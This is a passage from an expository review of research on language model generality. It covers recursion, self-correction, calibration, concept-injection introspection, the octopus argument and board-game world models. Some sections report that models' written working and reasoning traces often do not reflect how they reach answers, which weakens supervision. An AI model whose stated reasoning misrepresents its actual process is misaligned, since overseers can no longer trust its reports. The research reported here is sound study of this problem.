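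For recursion, the prompt gave an exact procedure for adding two numbers: add the last digits and the carry, record the result, remove those digits and repeat. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90 to 39 percent and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82 to 0 percent.

Qwen3-32B's written steps were even less reliable than its sums. For 55,900 + 40,560, it gave the correct answer, 96,460, but it recorded a zero at every step, and its final line of working would have returned 100,000. Of its 594 correct sums across all lengths, only 28 matched the result of its working. By contrast, the stated rules on ConceptARC nearly always matched the answers, so the reliability of a model's written account depends heavily on the model and the task.

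Barman and colleagues conclude that models have not fully learned to use abstraction or recursion. They did not test people, who would also fail a standard that requires perfect accuracy however long the numbers are. Most adults could add two 35-digit numbers on paper, with occasional slips, but few could reliably multiply a 13-digit number by another long one in a single attempt. A pupil who adds mentally and fills in the working afterwards would also fail the strict score for recursion, despite understanding addition.

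A fair test would give people the same problems and written procedure as the model, with limited space for working, and compare how quickly accuracy falls as the problems get longer and what kinds of errors occur. A person who understands the procedure should mostly make isolated slips in carrying or copying. Qwen3-32B recorded the right carry only about half the time, no better than guessing, which is good evidence that it was not following the procedure. The test should also include models with reasoning turned on, since all the high ARC-AGI scores came after developers began training models to reason at length.

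## Whether a model can check and report on its own thinking

Self-correction, self-knowledge and introspection are three kinds of reflection, and a model could have any one without the others, so each needs its own test. Suppose a model answers that a train journey takes three hours when it takes four. Self-correction would be finding and fixing the mistake. Self-knowledge would be rating the answer as unlikely to be right, even without being able to locate the mistake. Introspection would be truthfully reporting that it had guessed.

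### Reviews that made answers worse

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again. The models got no outside feedback. Accuracy usually fell:

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
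| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Earlier studies had reported gains, but their software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the review once the answer was right. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent. The model never had to decide whether to leave a right answer alone, which is the hardest part of the review. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge their own reasoning.

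The wording of the review prompt also mattered. Asking for "any serious problems" suggests that there are some, and GPT-4 Turbo's mathematics score fell 3.5 percentage points after one such review. When the prompt just asked the model to verify its answer, the score fell half a point, which is one question out of 200.

A formula from Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, explains why good models are especially at risk:

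change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Here a is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and h is the share of right answers that it spoils. A reviewer that repairs 40 percent of wrong answers and spoils 5 percent of right ones raises accuracy by 17.5 points if half of the first answers are right, but lowers it by 2.75 points if 95 percent are right. GPT-4's four-point loss on mathematics means that its first review spoiled between 4 and 9 percent of its right answers, a less dramatic failure than the paper's title suggests.

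### How models learned to backtrack

Reasoning models came later, and developers trained them in a way that rewards recovery from mistakes. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the key, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. A successful attempt can begin with a mistake. For example, a model might try x = 7, write that this gives 15 when the problem requires 17, and go back to try x = 8, which is correct. Training makes this correction more likely along with the rest of the attempt, whereas a model trained only to imitate flawless solutions gets no examples of corrections.

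*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a version of this argument for finding a route through a network of points. A model that copies shortest routes may not learn to leave a dead end, and its search can become exponentially long. Reinforcement learning teaches it to turn back, because its own attempts run into dead ends. A base model can then learn the same skill by imitating those attempts, so it needs text that includes failures and recoveries, which reinforcement learning is one way to produce.

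The evidence from real models is less clear. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) gives examples of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct checking itself and backtracking after reinforcement learning alone, without example solutions to copy. But *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that some base models already check themselves, and that reinforcement learning does not always make them check more often. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) describes a wider dispute over whether this training creates reasoning skills or amplifies existing ones. Given many attempts at each problem, base models can solve as many problems as models trained with reinforcement learning, which favours amplification.

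Models can backtrack without putting their reasoning into words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in internal vectors and tracked which multiple-choice option was ahead at each step. In 32 percent of cases, one option led for at least three steps before another replaced it and became the final answer. The abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question 72 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. The models were therefore usually dropping an answer that superficially resembled the question, although only 52 percent of the reversals ended on the right answer.

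### Unaided correction in newer models

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, used logic puzzles in which a model has to make a list of conditions true, such as "A or B" and "not A or C". Finding values that satisfy every condition can take a long search, but checking a proposed solution only means going down the list. They compared these puzzles with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge:

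| Model | Logic puzzles, before → after review | Expert questions, before → after review |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

On the puzzles, no model turned a right answer into a wrong one more than 2.1 percent of the time. On the expert questions, Gemini Pro corrected 10.6 percent of its answers and spoiled 9.3 percent, so its review helped only slightly more often than it hurt. Stav and colleagues compared two passes with one, so part of each gain may come from having a second try. Huang and colleagues had shown why methods should be compared using the same number of answers. With nine answers each from GPT-3.5, a simple majority vote scored 88.2 percent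 and a debate between copies of the model scored 83.0 percent.

Zhang tested 29 open models and found that a second pass could raise or lower accuracy. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. OLMo-3-7B failed in the opposite way from GPT-3.5. When asked whether to keep or change its answers to 1,319 mathematics problems, it explicitly chose to keep 869 and never effectively changed an answer. Only 533 of its answers were right, so it chose to keep at least 336 wrong ones.

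A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to see it, or because it has the knowledge and does not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The score is:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer / accuracy with it in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when a mistake appears to be its own rather than the user's. If a model reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time when the mistake is the user's and 20 percent when it appears to be its own, its blind spot is 75 percent. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent. Ignorance cannot explain the blind spot, because some of the errors were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3.

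Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 56.7 to 90.2 percent, almost matching the 90.8 percent of DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. Models therefore seem to have the ability to correct these errors but often don't use it by default. Tsui traced the blind spot to training data, because the typical example in ordinary instruction sets contains no words such as "Wait" or "However", while the typical example contains 30 in one set written by a reasoning model and 170 in another.

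Tsui then reduced the blind spot by 76 percent by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. Over 98 percent of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the model got better at correcting mathematical errors, which is a sign of real generality.

The figures still overstate what "Wait" could do in ordinary use. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so reconsidering is always appropriate, and the test does not measure how many right answers "Wait" would turn wrong. When Tsui put errors that models had made themselves in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. They may well have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

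### Real checks and text that resembles them

Reasoning models write a lot that sounds like checking, but a real check has to do some work that could expose an error. *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints* (2026) makes this distinction in its marking scheme. A response gets the highest label only if it carries out a substantive test, such as a simulation or a calculation with a changed assumption. Proposing a test earns a lower label, and restating the numbers does not count as a test.

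Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often further reasoning changes an answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models and marked each point where a model reached a possible answer. More than 90 percent of the passages between consecutive answers left the answer unchanged. In most cases, fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens and added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

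A check can be useful even when it only confirms the first answer. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has still checked it, and most first answers by a good model are right. Kang and colleagues also counted only what came after a first answer, so they left out any dead ends the model escaped before then. A stronger reason to doubt the checking is that the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checks are most needed. In a training experiment, training on solutions with more reflection raised accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers and only 0.3 points from later corrections.

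*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) looked at such passages in two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, and found that the passages mostly repeated the earlier reasoning. Text like this can easily satisfy the inattentive reader Constantin described.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to identify when a model settles on its answer internally. After each written step, they translated the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, and treated the answer as settled once the probability of the correct answer exceeded 30 percent. Across nine open models, at only 61.9 percent of steps did the internal state and the text match on whether the model had reached the answer. In 58 percent of the mismatches, the model kept writing out deliberation while its internal answer barely changed.

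To test whether those steps mattered, Li and colleagues replaced their text with other text. Final accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. This is good evidence that some of the apparent checking has no effect on the answer. However, the method tracks only the probability of the right answer, so it is less informative about cases where a model has settled on a wrong answer, which is when checking matters most.

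### Knowing which answers to trust

A model that cannot find its mistakes may still know which answers are risky. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that of all the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence, 90 percent are correct. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 78 right:

| Model | Confidence it states | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
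| A | 90% on 60 questions, 60% on 40 | 54 of 60, 24 of 40 |
| B | 78% on all 100 | 78 of 100 |
| C | 99% on 60 questions, 90% on 40 | 54 of 60, 24 of 40 |

The usual measure is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of questions. It is zero for A and B. For C, which is overconfident, it is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 30, or 17.4 points. But C is more useful than B in one respect, because its confidence separates the safer answers from the riskier ones. A simple correction could turn its 99 into 90 and its 90 into 60. No such correction would help B, because its confidence is accurate on average but the same for every question.

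This kind of information can turn self-correction from a net loss into a net gain. Suppose a review corrects 30 percent of wrong answers and makes 10 percent of right ones wrong. If model A reviews all 100 answers, it gains 6.6 correct answers and loses 7.8 on average. If it reviews only the 40 answers with lower confidence, it gains 4.8 and loses 2.4.

Zhang tried this with real models, using a small program that decided from signals in the first answer, including the model's confidence, whether to ask for a revision. On the yes-or-no reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8 percent with its first answers, 72.3 percent when it revised all of them, and 86.0 percent when the program selected which to revise. The model's own signals must therefore have contained some information about which answers to revise. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on the questions about cause and effect, accuracy stayed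 at 56.1 percent with the program, although revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7 percent.

Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records do not show that the program was always tested on questions it had not been tuned on. The program, which was trained on answers already marked right or wrong, is separate from the model and has to use the signals for it, just as something outside GPT-2 had to use its probabilities in 2019. This is a weaker ability than noticing its own doubt and deciding to look something up.

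### Asking a model about a planted concept

Models readily describe what they are thinking, but their training text is full of people doing the same, so a fluent description proves little. Even the rules that models stated in ConceptARC, which nearly always matched their answers, could have come from reading the puzzle again. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got round this by planting something in the model's internal state, so that there was a known fact for it to report. The method, called concept injection, has five steps:

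1. Lindsey asked the model to "Tell me about" a word, such as "dust", and recorded its internal state just before it replied.
2. Subtracting the average state for other words left a vector that stands for the concept.
3. A new prompt explained that researchers can inject thoughts into the model's network and asked whether it detected one.
4. While the model read the question and wrote its reply, Lindsey added the vector to its internal state at one layer. In control trials, Lindsey added nothing.
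5. Another model graded the replies. A success had to be coherent, report an injected thought, name the right concept, and report the injection before mentioning the concept.

The last condition matters because a model that has already written "dust" for no reason could infer from its own text that something is odd, without any access to its internal state.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials when the injection was at the layer and strength that worked best. None of the released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials. If half of all trials contained an injection, a successful report would almost always mean that there had been one, but after any other reply there would still be a 44 percent chance of an injection. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

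Lindsey tested whether an injection simply makes a model more likely to answer yes by injecting the same concepts during unrelated questions whose normal answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. Base models did no better than their false alarms would predict, so next-token training alone did not seem to produce the ability to detect injections. The explanation in the prompt also helped a great deal. When Lindsey left it out and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

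Other researchers have found similar effects in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a signal in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that success depends heavily on the prompt, though some evidence of detection remained after several controls for a bias towards answering yes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives evidence that noticing an injection and naming it are separate abilities, since models often notice that something has happened but make up what it was.

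### Two objections to the evidence

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that such experiments have not shown that models introspect. Their first objection concerns privileged access, the requirement that a report depend on something inside the model that an outsider could not work out from the input.

Singh and colleagues examined a type of test in which researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's internal state and ask the model to predict the groups from examples. One such test used sentences like "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and the same sentence with "hated" instead of "loved". Models did well, but the groups largely followed whether the sentence described something morally wrong, which anyone could tell by reading it. When Singh and colleagues made the groups arbitrary, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing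 the larger group. In another version, a simple classifier that saw only the input matched or beat the models.

Concept injection passes this test, because nothing in the text reveals the vector. The second objection is that a model might detect only that something is unusual, without representing it as a change in its own state. Singh and colleagues compare this to a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too large. The rule could be very accurate without monitoring anything in their sense.

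To separate the explanations, they added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, and left its internal state alone:

| Trial | A detector of anything unusual reports | A monitor of internal changes reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Nothing | Nothing |
| Injected vector | An injection | An injection |
| Prompt about an obsession | An injection | No injection |

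Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the first two kinds of trial, with few false alarms. But they often reported an injection on the third kind too. When Singh and colleagues had them choose among three options, a strange prompt, an injection or nothing, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose the last.

This undermines the claim that these two models recognise injections as injections. It is weaker evidence about Claude, which Singh and colleagues could not test because outsiders have no access to its internal state. Lindsey's successes also required the model to name the right concept, which it could not do just by detecting that something was abnormal. But the injected vector makes the model more likely to produce that concept's word anyway, so the two effects together might produce a correct report. The evidence supports the view that models can sometimes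 detect internal disturbances that the text does not reveal, but leaves open whether any model represents those disturbances as its own.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than others can

Introspect-Bench, which Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) presented in *Me, Myself, and π*, tests something else: whether a model can predict its own behaviour without first writing out any reasoning. It has four tasks:

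- The model predicts a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of the reply it would give to a prompt.
- It predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length.
- It sees one of its own replies and picks the question that produced it from five similar ones.
- It writes indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

Across ten models, scores ranged from 38 to 60 percent on the first task and from 36 to 61 percent on the third, where guessing would score 20 percent. Every model scored over 90 percent on the clues, so the models differ little on that task.

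Naphade and colleagues had other models make the same predictions, and on average each model predicted itself better than the others predicted it (p = 0.021). This partly answers the first objection, because the other models had the same input. But they may have done worse because they had no examples of the model's writing. A fairer test would give them a large sample of its past replies.

The benchmark does not answer the second objection. A model can predict its next word by starting the computation that would produce it, without representing that computation, just as a person can say which word they would use by beginning the sentence in their head. The benchmark also involves no tampering, so it cannot show whether a model can tell an internal change from a strange prompt. Naphade and colleagues left reports about internal states for later work.

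The dilemmas looked more promising because the right prediction can differ from the model's immediate answer. GPT-5.2 came much closer to its considered choice when asked to predict it than when it answered at once. But Naphade and colleagues also found that asking Qwen3-32B for a prediction made its attention spread more evenly over the text. They suspect this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the request may have improved the model's quick judgement without the model using any knowledge of itself.

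### Which of these abilities problem-solving needs

Self-correction matters most on long tasks, because errors accumulate. If each of 100 steps has a 99 percent chance of being right and any mistake ruins the result, the whole task succeeds 37 percent of the time. Catching and fixing nine errors out of ten raises that to 90 percent. An external program that runs the code or tests the equation can do the checking, and is usually more reliable than the model. But a model working on unfamiliar tasks will sometimes have no such program and will have to devise its own check.

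A solver can use self-knowledge to decide where to spend that effort, and when to ask someone or look something up. Even rough self-knowledge can be useful, as model C's overconfident ratings were. A solver with none has to check everything or nothing, and Zhang's results show that checking everything can be worse than not checking at all.

General problem-solving does not seem to require introspection in the strict sense. People are the standard example of general problem-solvers, yet Singh and colleagues point to research since the 1970s in which people often made up explanations of their own behaviour. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that models' written reasoning tended to improve accuracy most on the tasks where it was the poorest guide to when the model had settled on its answer, although one set of planning problems accounts for much of that pattern. Accurate reports of internal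 states would be more useful for supervision than for problem-solving, because supervisors otherwise have to judge a model's reasons from text that may have played no part in its answer.

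## Whether text alone can supply what generality needs

Reinforcement learning and examples of corrections made models better at fixing their own mistakes. Some critics think language models also lack something that no amount of text could supply, because text does not contain it. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that models lack meaning, and they use a story about an octopus to make their case.

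### The octopus argument

Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends the sort of praise that B used to send. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help. The argument behind the story has five steps:

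1. Form is the observable part of language, such as letters on a page. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to communicate.
2. A text predictor's training data contains only forms.
3. A learner cannot work out a relation between two sets of things if it sees only one of the sets.
4. A text predictor therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it sees.
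5. People always have new things to say, so the predictor will eventually fail when a good reply depends on what the words refer to.

In symbols, meaning is a set of pairs (e, i) of an expression e and an intent i, and understanding is recovering i from e. The octopus sees only e. Connecting words to what they stand for is called grounding. Bender and Koller point out that children get a lot of grounding, because they learn words for things that they and an adult are both paying attention to. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German from it.

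Computer code gives a simpler example. Suppose a model trains on all the Java programs on a large website but never sees one run. Bender and Koller say it could not learn to work out a program's output, because nothing in the code shows what the commands do. They concede that some code includes tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner that recognised these would have partial grounding.

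### Replies to the argument

Scott Alexander replies most directly to step 3, arguing that predicting text well involves modelling the world it describes. Text reflects facts about that world, since people write that coconuts are hard and grow on palms, but rarely that they melt. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that large models do learn the world's structure in this way, and that they learn the world as people see it.

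Structure can also help connect words to the things they refer to. Someone with a diagram of a railway network that uses invented station names could probably match the stations to those on a real map by their connections alone. This would fail if the network were a perfect ring, because every rotation would fit. The octopus has no equivalent of the real map, so it still could not pick out a coconut, but it might need only a few labelled examples to learn how.

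A second reply is that much of meaning lies in relations between words. Knowing what "uncle" means is largely knowing that an uncle is a parent's brother. Philosophers distinguish this inferential ability from the referential ability to recognise an uncle or a coconut. Base-9 sums, ciphers and invented languages test inferential ability almost exclusively. A model could therefore have real generality even if Bender and Koller are right about reference.

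Some philosophers also question whether a speaker must have had contact with a thing to refer to it. A person who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because other people use the word for elms. A model's words may refer in the same way. However, the person intends to use the word as others do, and it is unclear whether a language model has any such intention.

Step 5 is the easiest to test, and it has held up worst. When Bender and Koller typed a similar plea about a bear into GPT-2, it produced, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give usable advice. They have learned from more than text, so their success does not refute step 4, but answering the plea needs little grounding. Both the plea and the answer are text, and people have written a great deal about bears and sticks, whereas the octopus had only the chat of two islanders to learn from.

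### The layout of colours

Colour is a good test of how much structure text carries, because researchers can measure how similar two colours look. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied three text-trained models, including BERT, which learns to fill gaps in sentences instead of continuing them. They took the models' internal vectors for 18 common colour words in sentences such as "the skirt is red", and compared the distances between these vectors with the distances between the colours in a space based on human vision.

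BERT's best layer scored 0.24 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means the same ordering. This means its vectors matched human vision on roughly 62 percent of questions such as whether red is closer to orange than to blue, where chance is 50 percent. The agreement was no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colours. Warm colours generally matched better than cool ones.

Text therefore carries part of the layout of colours, though the match on this measure was weak. fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, so most of the match is available without a large model. Abdou and colleagues found a much closer match when they trained a program to convert the vectors into colour coordinates, but that program learned from labelled pairs, which the octopus lacks.

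### A board inferred from lists of moves

A board game is a simpler world, where researchers know the exact state at every moment. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of Othello, each written as a list of squares. They did not give it the rules or any image of the board. Legal moves are hard to guess from the list alone because, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, a single move can flip discs in several directions at once.

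The trained network's first choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. The researchers then trained a network without games that began with one of the four opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent. Memorizing whole games cannot explain this result, although different openings can lead to the same position.

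To see whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used a probe, a small program trained to read some fact from a network's internal state. Their best probe misidentified 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about 26 percent when they applied the same method to an untrained network. Linear probes, which are simpler, were wrong more than 20 percent of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that they failed because the network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. A linear probe trained with those labels works. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers trained it to read the wrong fact.

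### Why a readable board is not enough

A successful probe can also mislead, because it shows that information is present in a model but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, but the pond does not represent the word or use it for anything. To show that a model uses information, researchers have to change the information and see whether the output changes accordingly, as Todd and colleagues did with function vectors.

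Li and colleagues altered the Othello network's internal state until the probe's output showed that one square had changed. The network's set of predicted moves then contained an average of 0.12 errors for the new board, compared with 2.68 if the alteration had had no effect. For boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. These impossible boards are the best evidence that the network uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves, because it could not have learned which moves are legal on them from similar games. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven different language models on Othello and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board.

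Chess gives a less encouraging result. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models on lists of chess moves and had an attacker play White against them. The attacker made only legal moves and tried to provoke an illegal reply. The table shows how often it succeeded against models trained on random games to predict the next token:

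| How White chose its moves | 500,000 training games | 2 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move the model thought likeliest | 41.9% | 40.8% | 17.2% |
| At random | 95.4% | 85.4% | 67.3% |
| The move that most misled a probe of the board | 88.6% | 77.9% | 54.1% |
| The move that made an illegal reply likeliest | 99.6% | 99.9% | 97.2% |

Training on more games helped when White played the moves that the model rated most likely, but hardly helped against the strongest attack. Choosing White's moves to mislead the probe was a weaker attack than choosing them at random. This suggests that the model did not choose its own moves using the board that the probe read, and Balogh and Jelasity conclude that this was true of most of their models.

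These rates look worse than Othello's partly because they count whole games, so a single illegal move makes the whole game a failure. People playing chess blindfolded also lose track of pieces. Still, the attacks show that a model can follow the rules in ordinary games even if its representation of the board is unreliable elsewhere. Such a model's generality is somewhere between real and spurious.

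Information can also be readable in a model's internal state long before it has any visible effect on the model's answers. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested six sizes of the language model Pythia at eight points in training. A probe could read the target information almost perfectly from the first point onward. But when Xun pushed the internal state in the direction the probe used, the answers did not detectably change in 43 of the 48 cases, got worse in four and improved in one.

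Xun changed the state in only one place, which may be too weak a test. Li and colleagues edited five layers in a row because they expected later layers to draw on information that a single edit would leave unchanged. Xun's result is a good reason not to assume that a model uses a fact just because the fact can be read from its state, but it does not prove that the model ignores the fact.

### Whether language and reasoning come apart

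Learning the structure of colours or a game board still falls far short of general reasoning. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) separates formal competence (getting the words and grammar right) from functional competence (using language to reason, keep track of a situation or understand other people). In brain scans, the regions that process language respond when people read sentences but not when they do arithmetic or logic. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems.

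From this, Mahowald and colleagues predict that next-word training will produce fluent models whose reasoning stays patchy, and that good reasoning will need mechanisms separate from those for language. Developers could build in these mechanisms, or the mechanisms could form during training. Part of their evidence was that GPT-3 wrote good English but had trouble adding three-digit numbers. They accept that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much functional competence, because language conveys so much about the world.

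Lupyan and colleagues think that language, besides conveying thoughts, gives people a vocabulary of abstractions that earlier generations worked out and that are much easier to learn than to invent. People without number words, for example, struggle to represent exact quantities. On this view, a large enough model that learns to predict text well should acquire abilities that work across many subjects, while AI trained without language should struggle with analogies and with working out what other people are thinking.

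Language may help to build an ability that later works without it, which would make the evidence from people less contradictory than it looks. Lupyan and colleagues cite studies in which people with language impairments did worse on supposedly non-verbal reasoning, which conflicts with the cases of people who could still play chess or do arithmetic after losing language. But they also report that deaf children who grow up without a sign language have difficulty understanding other minds, while adults who lose language mostly do not. The brain scans show which regions adults use, but not how those regions acquired their skills.

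Rothschild (2024) argues in *Language and Thought* that AI development has already served as an experiment on this question, since only systems trained extensively on language reason well across many domains. Rothschild attributes this to compression. Thirty seconds of low-quality video takes about 2.5 megabytes, nearly as much as the 3 megabytes of *War and Peace*, so a model predicting text has far fewer irrelevant details to get right. This evidence is suggestive, but developers have also put enormous effort into language models, which may account for some of their advantage. Lupyan and colleagues say that the most direct test would be to systematically compare networks trained with and without language.

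Reasoning models fit parts of both views. As Mahowald and colleagues would expect, they needed training beyond next-token prediction. But much of their improvement comes from writing more language before they answer, which supports the view of Lupyan and colleagues, and Rothschild also counts them as support for it. A clearer test would be to look for separate parts of a model that produce grammatical sentences and that reason, and see whether disabling one leaves the other intact.

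### Practice on sequences without meaning

If reasoning partly needs something that is not linguistic, a model might learn it by training on something other than language. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) gave small language models a short warm-up on meaningless symbols before training them on ordinary text. The warm-up simulated a stack, a kind of memory in which the last item added is the first removed. After "add A, add B, remove, add C", the stack holds A and C.

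The warm-up used about 1 percent as many tokens as the language training. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on questions that require several facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Scores on one set rose by up to 3.9 points out of 100. The models improved on questions where each step depends on the one before, but not consistently on questions that compare separate facts. They were no better at predicting ordinary text, and the larger one was slightly worse.

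The benefit depended on the warm-up task and its timing. In a queue, the first item added is the first removed, so the same instructions leave B and C. Models warmed up on queues did worse on the questions than models given no warm-up. Mixing the stack task in with the language training helped less than doing it first, and doing it afterwards did not help.

This modestly supports Mahowald and colleagues, because models that predicted text equally well differed in how well they learned to reason. It is weak evidence against Lupyan and colleagues, since language still made up nearly all of the training. The models had only 135 and 360 million weights, and a larger one might learn the same skill from text alone. Shinnick and colleagues cite earlier work in which abstract warm-ups also helped a model with 1.3 billion weights, still far smaller than the leading models.

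### Models that learn from more than text

Leading models are no longer a test of what text alone can do. Many are trained on images paired with words, a kind of grounding that Bender and Koller said could teach some meaning. (Models may still be weaker with images, as those tested on ConceptARC did much better with text.) Coding agents run programs and read the results. In reinforcement learning, a model may be rewarded only if its program works. That depends on what the commands do rather than how the code reads, so the reward provides information that the imagined Java model lacked.

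So when a current model describes a photograph or repairs a program, its success neither confirms nor refutes the octopus argument. The remaining evidence about text alone comes from systems with simpler training, such as BERT, the Othello and chess networks, and base models, including the Llama model in the invented-language study, whose results were mixed. Even web text contains a sort of grounding, including program outputs and colour codes that give "orange" a numerical value.

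A fairer test of the octopus argument would start with a base model trained only on text. Researchers could connect it to a camera, teach it the names of a few objects, and count how many more examples it needs to name the rest. They could then repeat the test with a network that has had no language training. If the text-trained model needed far fewer examples, text would have supplied most of what a model needs to connect words to things, though not the connection itself.

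## What breadth of success shows about generality

Each experiment so far tested one capacity. Most people who call a model general do so simply because it does well at many things. This breadth is easy to observe, but it is hard to interpret because a model could succeed at a thousand tasks either by using a few abilities that work everywhere or by having practised each task separately.

### Generality as an average over tasks

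*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes that evaluators measure how broadly and reliably a model performs instead of how intelligent it is. One reason it gives is that intelligence tests predict usefulness poorly. The models with the best ARC-AGI scores are not always the ones that users prefer on LMArena, a site where they vote between models' answers.

Their definition gives a model a score f(t) between 0 and 1 on every task t and takes the average:

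generality = average of f(t) over tasks drawn from Q

Q is a probability distribution that gives how often each task comes up. The definition doesn't assume that a fixed set of tasks can stand for all the others, or that a hidden property called intelligence produces the scores. Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One optimises only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. Another looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and finds none that meets the conflicting demands of the three sports. The third optimises for all three and succeeds.

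But the third engineer knew that polo was coming. A robot that could play polo after practising only handball and badminton would be much better evidence of real generality, but it would score no higher under the definition.

The average also depends heavily on Q. Suppose a model gets 90 percent on programming and 30 percent on judging research ideas. Its average is 78 percent if four fifths of the tasks are programming and 42 percent if one fifth are.

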